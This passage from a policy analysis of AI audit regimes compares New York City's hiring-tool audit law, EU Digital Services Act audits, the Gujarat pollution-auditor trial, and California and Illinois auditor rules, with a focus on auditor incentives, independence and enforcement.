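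Still, the audits changed some companies' behaviour. Interviewees described clients who first denied that their tools could be biased, then panicked, then accepted the findings. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. Dropping the tools removes their bias, but the human recruiters who replace them may be no fairer, and no law requires employers to publish a ratio for human recruiters.

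### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge, mostly waited for complaints, and few came. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

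The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A low number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence of how many employers were complying.

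The agency had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. City staff had not followed their own formal procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

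Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so neither could show how many employers should have had an audit and didn't. The agency relied on outside researchers to find the audits it was supposed to police, taking its list from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union.

Sources disagree about whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the law allows such investigations but that the agency rarely conducted them. The Comptroller is probably right, since the agency blamed a lack of resources in its reply, as Timko and Schmidt summarise it. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint and would not promise to investigate all 17 potential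 violations.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in 2026, and the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. Because WilmerHale expects tougher investigations, its *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If published audits become much more common while the law's text stays the same, weak enforcement will seem to have been the main cause of the early failure.

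### Which part of the law failed

A more basic cause of the scarcity of audits is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies rent the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35% and work history 25%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each, so it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

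Campaigners had asked the city to drop this test, and industry groups had asked the city to keep it. Wright and colleagues' survey got answers from 26 employers, about 7% of those contacted, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. All 26 had an interest in giving that answer, but it fits what the auditors heard from clients, and it is very hard for outsiders to disprove.

Better enforcement would fix part of this. Taxpayers also calculate their own bills, and that system works because the tax office can demand their records. New York could have asked a random sample of employers how they weighed their tools' scores. That would have caught employers that misdescribed their hiring process, but not those that had actually designed it to fall outside the law. To cover them, the city would need a wider definition, such as the one Wright and colleagues propose, which includes any system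 that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also want a central public collection of audits, which would at least show who had filed one.

The audit method limited how useful each audit was, rather than how many were done. Even with full compliance, the public would get ratios for sex and race but nothing on age or disability. An auditor could still choose flattering data, and an employer could still ignore a bad result. A city that fixed the definition and the enforcement but not the method would have many more audits of doubtful quality.

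New York City never clearly required most employers to have an audit, so its law is poor evidence that required audits can't work. It is much better evidence that a legislature can pass an audit requirement, announce it as the first of its kind and get very little auditing.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's law is clearer about who must act. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, so a missing report would be obvious.

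The auditor checks whether the company meets duties that range from explaining to users why the platform removed a post to reducing "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. The company must open its data and premises to the auditor and answer questions. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to say what it will do, or to justify doing something else. New York's law does not require such a response.

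The first audit reports under the European law appeared in late 2024. EY audited Meta, KPMG audited TikTok and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia's auditor was Holistic AI, a specialist firm that had also worked under New York's law. One of its reports there gave no impact ratios for race. When Groves and colleagues did their interviews, the big consulting firms offering audits under the European law were not doing any under New York's. Large, regular contracts seem to attract large firms, but this does not prove that the firms know how to audit a recommendation algorithm.

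The overall opinions are hard to compare. An auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that met 59 of 60 duties would get the same overall opinion as one that met 20. To learn how often the audits found non-compliance, readers have to count the individual conclusions and consider how serious each failure was.

The depth of an audit is also likely to depend on the duty being audited. An auditor can easily check that a platform keeps a searchable archive of its advertisements. But the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and it sets no numerical standard for them. Suppose a platform says it has changed its recommendations to protect teenagers with eating disorders. A cautious auditor might confirm that staff assessed the risk, approved the change and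 documented the process. To find out whether teenagers now see less of the harmful material, the auditor would need to run experiments or study real feeds, and two competent auditors might still disagree about how much improvement is enough.

### The researchers' right to data

Researchers are better placed to do that kind of study, and Article 40 gives them two routes to the data. One covers material that is public on the platform, such as posts and how often people viewed them, and is open to non-profit groups as well as universities. The other covers internal data and is only for vetted researchers. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. The regulator then tells the platform to hand it over. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data,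 or if disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets.

Researchers could first apply for internal data on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, about 20 months after the Act came fully into force. A study needs time for the application, any dispute with the platform, the analysis and publication, so the first year's results are weak evidence of what researchers can learn from this access.

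Access to public data has a longer history, much of it involving obstruction by platforms. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including denying researchers proper access. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public data automatically, much as AI companies' terms have forbidden adversarial testing. The decision was the Commission's first finding that a platform had broken the Act, and it came two years after the investigation began.

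Companies can therefore resist a right of access, and researchers can't enforce it quickly on their own. A fine at the end of 2025 came too late to help a team that wanted to study an election campaign on X in 2024, but the Commission could at least punish the refusal.

### What each route brought to light

Required audits produced information that nobody outside the companies could have calculated. The impact ratios in New York, for example, depend on employers' own records. Europe's audits cover every large platform every year, including platforms that don't interest researchers.

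Independent researchers found out whether New York City's audit requirement was working. Students with no special access showed how few audits were visible, and researchers learned from interviews that some audit clients were hiding theirs. The city used lists from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union to choose which companies to review. The official auditors had no reason to publish any of this, since each was working on one client's tool. A government that relied on required audits alone might have concluded from 386 mostly excellent ratios that hiring software in New York was fair.

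That favours having both, but it doesn't show that guaranteed access to data would have been better than audits. The New York researchers had no such guarantee, and they could not calculate any employer's ratio. The two approaches can be compared directly in Europe. Suppose auditors and vetted researchers both examined whether a platform's changes had reduced teenagers' exposure to a certain harm. If the auditors passed the platform but the researchers found no reduction, legislators would have reason to doubt that the audits were thorough.

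### How far this carries over to frontier models

Some of New York's problems should be much smaller in Illinois, whose audit duty begins in 2028. It will cover a handful of very large companies rather than thousands of employers, so the state can ask each one for its report. A frontier developer also owns the model and the records, so its auditor won't depend on a vendor for access. In these respects, the Illinois audits will be more like Europe's platform audits than New York's hiring audits.

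An Illinois developer could regain a different kind of discretion, because it writes the safety framework that its auditor checks. New York's employers also had good reason to hide bad results from people who might sue. An AI developer facing lawsuits over a dangerous model would have at least as much reason to want a mildly worded audit.

The measurement problem is worse for frontier models, because tests for loss of control have no settled formula like the impact ratio. Compliance audits partly avoid this problem by checking procedures, as the European auditors can. Evidence from either law is therefore more useful for judging whether companies will follow an audit requirement than for judging whether an audit can detect a catastrophic risk.

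Staffing may matter as much as the text of the law. New York gave enforcement to an agency that said it lacked the expertise, and more than two years passed before the Comptroller published findings. The Illinois Attorney General will need staff who can read a technical audit and notice what the auditor left out.

After two or three rounds, the most useful record from Illinois, besides what the auditors asked to see and what faults they found, would include:

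- which developers the state thinks the law covers, and which of them filed a report on time;
- how specific each developer's promises were, and whether they became vaguer once audits began;
- what a second team found when it checked a sample of the same audits.

The last item matters most, because the Comptroller found 17 potential violations by repeating a review that had found only one. Illinois could repeat audits at low cost by checking a sample. If five developers each had an audit covering 40 promises, a second team could recheck eight from each, or 40 in all. If the auditors had passed all 40 and the second team found ten broken, the requirement would be producing false reassurance. If the second team found only one broken, the compliance audits would probably be reliable, and critics would do better to challenge the promises than the auditors.

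## Who chooses, pays and accredits auditors

Repeating a sample of audits exposes the bad ones and gives auditors who know their work may be repeated a reason to do it properly the first time. Without such a reason, requiring audits and only enabling them can both fail, because a company can shop for a lenient auditor whether a law requires the audit or a customer requests it. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in India.

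### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to be audited every year. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who measures its pollution three times a year and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues spent two years testing a different arrangement with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

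The existing system had many formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then asked a court to scrap the audits because the regulator didn't follow up on them.

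The researchers left about half the factories in the old system and made four changes for the rest:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
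4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made unannounced visits to some factories under the old system to measure how honest their auditors were. At those factories, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to make such a false report.

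Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two arrangements and still found the improvement. The same firm reported differently depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its reports, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

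The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that each change depends on the others to work. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still accept a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. With repeat visits alone, factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. The package also didn't lead more factories to file a report. About 70% of factories in the new arrangement filed one each year, similar to the rest, so the package would not have solved New York City's problem of missing audits.

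A second team can test the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. A second team can also recheck the impact ratio of a hiring tool, or whether a developer kept its promise to test every model before release. Judgments about loss of control are much harder to recheck, because two honest teams may disagree. Gujarat's warning that safeguards can fail therefore applies to AI audits more easily than its remedy does. The old system there certified auditors, rotated them and threatened them with removal, but more than a quarter of its audits were still false.

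### When honesty costs money

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and cares only about money. It will report the fault if

p × L > r × F

Here p is the chance that someone catches a false clean report, and L is what the auditor would then lose. The variable r is how much reporting the fault raises the chance of losing the client, and F is the client's future fees.

If reporting the fault adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing a client worth $4 million, reporting it costs the auditor $2 million on average. If getting caught hiding the fault would cost the auditor $10 million, reporting it makes financial sense only when the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Small changes in the arrangement can change that threshold a lot.

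| Situation | r | F | L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | $4 million | $10 million | 20% |
| A regulator assigns the auditor, and the company has little influence | 0.05 | $4 million | $10 million | 2% |
| The client also buys $16 million of consulting | 0.5 | $20 million | $10 million | 100%, which is impossible |
| Getting caught costs the auditor less | 0.5 | $4 million | $3 million | 67% |

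r includes only the added chance of losing the client because of what the auditor reports. Under random assignment, an auditor might have a one-in-three chance of getting the same company next year, but if that chance doesn't depend on the auditor's report, r is zero.

p is also lower than the share of audits that a second team repeats, because the team can miss faults that auditors have hidden. If it repeats 20% of audits and spots half of the hidden faults in them, p is only 10%, which is too low to make honesty more profitable than hiding faults in the starting case.

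An auditor can also avoid the dilemma by not looking for faults. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault. Skipping it saves $1 million. Even if someone were certain to catch every missed fault, and each one cost the auditor $10 million, the expected loss from skipping the test would also be $1 million, and the auditor would never have to upset the client. Punishing auditors only for the faults they miss is therefore too weak. Somebody has to check that they did the work, as the repeat readings in Gujarat did at both clean and dirty factories.

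The same pressure can affect evaluators that charge nothing, such as METR, if they could lose their access to a company's models. A non-profit whose influence rests on its reputation has a lot to lose if it wrongly gives a system a clean report, and its staff may care more about the findings than the money. But lawmakers writing rules for every auditor can't assume that all of them will have such staff.

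### Evidence from other industries

Raji and colleagues collected studies of auditor independence in other fields, and most had results similar to the Gujarat trial's. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick a lenient one. Emissions-testing stations with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that broke the standard. Pay consultants that also sold other services recommended higher salaries for chief executives. One study, however, found that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

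Clients can influence an auditor without threatening to leave. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and a co-author analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers and, according to Raji and colleagues, found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Research on a credit rating agency, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggests that business interests distort judgment even when expertise is available. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business.

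Changing auditors regularly would limit how close they become to a frontier developer, but each new team might need months to learn how the developer trains and monitors its models. The evidence from accounting is mixed. One study found few benefits when the partner leading an audit changed, but companies corrected their past accounts more often in the following two years, which suggests that new partners notice some errors their predecessors missed.

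The most famous failure of auditor independence in the United States involved Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a very lucrative client, which means that F in the formula had become very large.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricted the other services auditors may sell to their clients and required audit firms to change the lead partner on each audit periodically. There is some evidence that the oversight works. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, who mostly audited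 foreign companies.

But public companies kept paying their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not impose that requirement. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. US accounting therefore offers evidence that inspecting auditors helps even when the client pays them. The Gujarat trial suggests that a government could improve audits further by also changing who chooses and pays the auditors, though nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

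### Bounties and clawbacks

A government could instead pay auditors for each unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to show how this could backfire. In such a model, players tend to copy the strategies that earn others the most, and the researcher calculates which strategies become common.

The main version has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor can either invest in good tools and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or save the money and catch none. The government can't tell good auditors from poor ones, but the companies can. A company may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it faces a good auditor.

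Bova compares two ways of paying the auditors. "Adversarial Incentives" are a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Under "Vigilant Incentives", every auditor gets a payment but has to return it if it missed an unsafe company. In the model's main example, the payment is 1.2 units and good tools leave an auditor 1 unit worse off, which gives these average profits:

| What companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Clawback, good auditor | Clawback, poor auditor |
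|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The companies in the last row are the ones an auditor can influence. Under the bounty, a good auditor deters them from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and can't recover the cost of its tools. Auditors then stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the clawback, a good auditor keeps its payment because the companies behave safely, while a poor one has to return its payment.

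The clawback has weaknesses too. When every company is safe, a poor auditor earns more than a good one, so auditors can grow complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. The payment in this example is also too small to make good tools worthwhile if companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does. A larger payment would fix that, but more companies would then slow down for safety when the risks were too low to justify the delay.

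The model assumes that the government eventually learns which unsafe companies an auditor missed by tracking AI incidents. For a catastrophic risk, that could be far too late. Repeating a sample of audits would reveal the missed companies earlier. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked roughly like this, since an auditor could earn it for a correct reading whether the factory was clean or dirty.

Bova also found that the incentives worked less well with about ten AI companies than with 50, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Bova's model is therefore a poor guide to how large a payment should be. The warning about bounties is easier to accept because the reasoning is simple. An auditor who earns money only when companies behave badly loses income by preventing bad behaviour. That applies less to independent researchers, who can collect a bounty for a flaw in one system and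 move on to another.

### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

Deb Raji, the computer scientist who later led *Outsider Oversight*, made an early proposal for AI audits. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes her plan for an independent board that would certify auditors, set standards for their work and oversee each audit. Companies would have to give certified auditors data through a regulator. Raji thought the Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, could share some of the access it already has.

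A year later, Raji and colleagues argued that companies should ideally neither choose nor directly pay their auditors. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or a central fund could pay. The board could also make auditors rotate, discipline those who broke its standards and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit. In the schemes they surveyed, from toys to company accounts, third-party auditors chosen and paid by the company always needed accreditation. Accreditation is therefore the usual remedy for this conflict of interest, but it was not enough in Gujarat.

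Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, worry more about the tests auditors use. In less than a year, ChatGPT's underlying model changed several times and it gained the ability to handle images, so an audit standard written for its first release would soon have been inadequate. A fixed test may also leak into a model's training data. They want developers, regulators and people whom AI might harm to take part in a standing board that keeps revising audit methods.

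Such a board could also help auditors bargain. Manheim and colleagues think confidentiality agreements should be public, so that readers know what an auditor may not disclose. An auditor that is alone in insisting on this may lose the contract to one that doesn't, but a board could require it of everyone.

They also want auditors to report a fault even if the company repairs it during the audit. Otherwise, a developer could build a system carelessly, let the auditor find the problems, fix those and publish a clean report. Readers would never learn that the company's own checks had failed. The auditor would in effect be working as part of the development team, and would probably miss some faults.

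Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties. An auditor might qualify to examine a company's security but not its tests for biological weapons, and several specialists could form a consortium to cover everything. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They model their "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB.

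Britain's 2025 roadmap relies on a voluntary code of ethics, so an auditor that ignores the code can keep working. The code may still be useful in a young field, where many bad audits come from ignorance, but it does little to deter an auditor that knows how to do the work and has a financial reason not to.

California's registry mostly collects information. AB 1405, as published by CalMatters, requires an auditor to list the state laws it works under and any accreditations it holds. The auditor must also submit an operating procedure that includes the standards it follows and its reasons for believing its methods are accurate. Auditors don't have to take an exam, and the state must make clear on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The responsible agency can add professional standards later.

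Two provisions of AB 1405 should make false audit reports easier to catch. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, so an investigator can check whether they did the work. They also may not stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the state or punish them for it, which helps because the people who carried out an audit are the most likely to know if it was a sham.

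| Design | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What helps to expose a false report | What a bad auditor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | The researchers chose at random; a central pool paid | A second team repeated 20% of readings | Part of its fee, and perhaps its certification |
| Raji and colleagues | Ideally a regulator or accreditation body chooses, or a central fund pays | Monitoring by an oversight board | Its standing with the board |
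| Brundage and colleagues | The company, under standard terms, while others develop new payment models | Independent, published reviews of audit quality | Its accreditation |
| British roadmap | The company | Better methods and a voluntary code | Nothing it needs in order to work |
| California's AB 1405 | The company | Complaints, whistleblowers and ten years of records | The right to sell covered audits |

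California's registry resembles Gujarat's old audit system more than the new one. The company chooses and pays its auditor, the state can remove bad auditors, and no second team routinely repeats their work. The agency could probably reduce the danger by using its power to set professional standards for auditors, but the company would still choose its auditor.

### Who should pay

An audit can be honest even when the company pays for it. SB 813's rule against payment that depends on the result prevents the crudest bargain, but it doesn't change r or F, because the company can still pay in full for a damning report and hire a different auditor the next year.

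Anthropic's 2026 framework, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests paying evaluators with government money or pooled funding so that they don't depend on any one developer. A pooled fund could also pay for repeat audits. Suppose six frontier developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund. After spending $4 million on each company's audit, it would have $6 million left, enough to repeat three audits if each repeat cost half as much as the original.

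Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms served hundreds of factories. An audit fund might have only three or four qualified teams to choose from, and some might lack the skills to audit a particular developer. The fund could still draw at random from the teams that have those skills. The developer could object to a real conflict of interest, such as a team that also advises a rival, but would have to give its reason and accept the next team drawn.

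Whoever controls the fund would gain influence over the auditors. An official who wanted a national company to succeed could quietly stop hiring the auditors most critical of it. A fixed budget for several years and a public draw would make that harder. Universities or foundations could also pay for some of the repeat audits.

A voluntary scheme can pay auditors from a fund only if companies agree to join. A government could encourage companies to join by reserving certain contracts for those that accept an assigned auditor. But a company that volunteered can withdraw after a bad report, so its auditors always have some reason to avoid upsetting it. A legal requirement can remove that reason, which is one of its advantages over a voluntary scheme.

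Illinois gave up much of this advantage by letting developers hire their own auditors, and it relies on disclosure instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that each audit report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe how the auditor manages them. The lead auditor must also sign the report. An official could learn a lot from these details, such as whether the lead auditor used to work for the developer, but the developer still decides whether to hire the auditor again the next year.

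### Liability and removal

Auditors have more to lose from a false report if the people it harms can sue. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which opposed AB 1405, argued that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. They had a point, although they also had an interest in making audits hard to introduce. AB 1405 creates no new right to sue over a negligent audit, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary law. It would often be hard to prove that a better audit would have prevented the harm.

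Liability is also limited by the auditor's assets. If an auditor has $5 million, a court can't take $10 million from it. With that limit, p would have to exceed 40% in the starting case above for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty. Insurance could compensate victims beyond the limit, but the insurer would bear the extra loss, which would affect the auditor only through higher premiums or closer supervision.

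Unlimited liability might drive small non-profits out of the field and leave the work to large firms with good lawyers. A cap on liability could prevent this. With a cap of three times a $4 million fee, an auditor could lose up to $12 million, and p would have to exceed about 17%. The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose wouldn't protect a negligent auditor, because it covers only auditors who follow good practice.

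Regulators can punish an auditor without waiting for a lawsuit. SB 813 directs the state to consider suspending an independent verification organization for reasons including false statements in its reports, damaging conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. An organization that lost this status could apparently still sell ordinary covered audits as long as it stayed on the registry.

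Removing an auditor is a severe threat only if the regulator might carry it out. When there are very few qualified auditors, removing one could leave companies unable to meet a legal requirement, and the auditor will know this. Smaller penalties are easier to impose. A regulator could fine the auditor, make it repeat the work at its own expense or ban the individuals responsible. In Gujarat, nobody had to shut down the least accurate auditors, who earned a third less per audit than the most accurate.

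### Whether a registry could keep out critics

Stricter rules for auditors carry a greater risk of excluding people whom companies dislike. California's registry is meant to make audits more trustworthy, but AB 1405 also provides that "a person shall not offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls or processes needed to comply with state law, so the ban does not seem to apply to covert tests of a hiring tool or measurements of a model's hacking skill. Other kinds of independent work are less clearly exempt.

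California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide. Suppose a journalist sends a chatbot 500 such messages and publishes the share of replies that didn't refer her to a crisis hotline. She could argue that she assessed nothing internal, because she saw only the outputs. The company could reply that she tested a process required by state law, which is almost what the definition describes.

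An academic who used leaked records to check whether a developer had followed its published safety framework would be in a weaker position, because she would be directly examining internal controls that state law requires. METR's reviews of Anthropic's internal monitoring might count for the same reason. If so, METR would have to register, and its free use of Anthropic's models and its staff's friendships at AI companies might raise questions under the rule on impaired objectivity.

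Critics have one good defence in the wording of AB 1405, which defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". The registry is for AI auditors, so an academic working without a client might be unable to register. If the ban still applied to her, nobody could lawfully assess a system without a client. A court might find that result so strange that it would read the ban as covering only auditors who work for someone else.

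The penalties are also lighter than the ban suggests, since AB 1405 sets no specific penalty for people who never registered. Even so, a company's lawyer could quote the ban in a threatening letter, and a cautious university might tell its researcher to stop. Longpre and colleagues found that AI companies' terms of service had a similar effect.

Registration would solve the problem for some critics but create new ones for others. A campaign group suing a developer may have an interest that impairs its objectivity, and if so, it could not conduct a covered audit of that developer. The duties on registered auditors, such as giving the company a signed report with suggested fixes, suit a hired consultant better than a journalist.

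The fee could matter too. AB 1405 caps it at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the cap is low only if the scheme is cheap or many auditors register. If the scheme cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors shared the bill equally, each would pay $50,000. A large accountancy firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might have to spend several months of a researcher's salary on it.

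The state agency can write regulations and could use them to remove most of this uncertainty before the ban begins. It could define a covered audit as one commissioned to show compliance, which would exclude journalists and academics who test on their own initiative. A critic who wanted the benefits of registration could still apply. The agency could also charge small organisations less.

In the 2021 proposal that Stanford HAI describes, certification instead gives an auditor access to a company's data. A registry built that way could refuse biased or careless applicants, who could still test the product from outside.

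## Whether a requirement should wait until auditors and standards exist

Repeat audits and random assignment both depend on enough competent auditors, and almost everyone in this debate thinks there are too few. Opponents of an audit requirement say governments should therefore wait. They argue that if governments require audits before people agree on what a good one involves, companies will buy audits that are only paperwork, and poor methods will become hard to replace. Supporters reply that few people will build an auditing business until a law guarantees them customers.

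### The case for waiting

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They said the field lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct for auditors and the resources for complex audits. They also said an auditor's credentials and professional standards may matter even more than whether the auditor is an outsider.

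The Illinois law gives them a good example. According to the committee, the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in the accountancy publication CPA Practice Advisor, criticizes the law for describing a profession that doesn't exist. An auditor could borrow accountants' rules on planning, evidence and independence, but those rules don't cover how to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly.

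The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 even after legislators made clear that audits would stay voluntary. It feared that the state would favour particular methods before the field had matured, and that customers and courts would trust any auditor with state approval. It wanted legislators to decide first which uses of AI need an outside check, and in the meantime to require companies to assess the impact of their own high-risk systems.

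The alliance also warned that each state might adopt its own rules for the same work. TechNet, another trade group, pointed to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut. If three states define an adequate test of one chatbot differently, its maker may have to pay for three audits, though the public won't learn three times as much from them. A July 2026 draft of SB 813 offered a partial remedy by accepting audits prepared for substantially similar schemes elsewhere.

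The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the standards commission in that draft. It argued that seven people could not know enough to judge audit methods for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. Legislators later dropped the commission. The objection is convincing for a body that covers all of AI, but a body that covered only frontier models would need a much narrower range of expertise, and many years would be too long to wait for a consensus.

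These groups say that the field lacks rules for auditors, but they opposed bills that would have begun to supply some. The Business Software Alliance replies that California should build on international standards, and says in a separate statement that the two bills "put the cart before the horse". But it doesn't say in its letter how mature the field would have to be before a state could act.

### Who has changed their mind

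The dispute over timing is older than the current laws. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, summarises comments from companies and campaigners. TechNet called compulsory third-party audits premature. HRPA, a human resources group, opposed them in employment because mature standards for measuring bias did not yet exist. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for some issues, including testing before release. But the research centre GovAI wanted to require third-party audits of the most general models before and after release.

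OpenAI has since changed its position the most. By September 2026 it supported both of California's laws on auditors and wanted Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It thus disagreed with its own trade association, the Business Software Alliance, which still prefers compulsory impact assessments, as it did in its comments to NTIA. TechNet opposed even the voluntary scheme in SB 813.

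NTIA accepted that standards were scarce and that audits could burden small businesses, but it still favoured requiring evaluations where the risk warranted them. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre, one of the commenters, put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A $500,000 audit would cost a start-up that earns $2 million a year a quarter of its revenue. It would cost the smallest developer with an audit duty in Illinois 0.1% of its revenue. Cost is therefore a much better reason to delay audits of small companies' products than to delay audits of frontier developers.

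### The case for creating demand first

Another commenter, Protofect, told NTIA that companies have little reason to buy an outside audit unless a law, a client or a partner demands one. Partnership on AI reached a similar conclusion. A firm that trains twenty people to test frontier models has to pay them even when no developer hires it. A law with a fixed start date would let the firm, its investors and its recruits plan for the work.

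The EU's experience with large platforms partly supports this, since big audit firms took on the work once the Digital Services Act required it. But demand alone doesn't make auditors reliable. Gujarat had required pollution audits for years before the trial there, and its auditors were still filing false reports.

Brundage and colleagues want regular public estimates of how many audits of a given quality the field can supply, so that legislators can increase demand without asking for so many that auditors do less thorough work.

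### How many auditors there are

Britain has the most detailed market figures, but they are easy to misread. In its 2025 roadmap, the government counted more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market, with about 12,500 staff and £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of economic output. The roadmap also cites the government's November 2024 analysis, which identified an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms. The larger number may include foreign companies that operate in Britain.

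Both numbers cover the whole assurance market, including software tools and other services, and the roadmap describes third-party firms as a fairly small part of it. The roadmap also says the quality of assurance products and services is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Assurance companies told the government that they struggled to find staff who combined technical, legal and governance skills. Probably few of the 12,500 could test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons.

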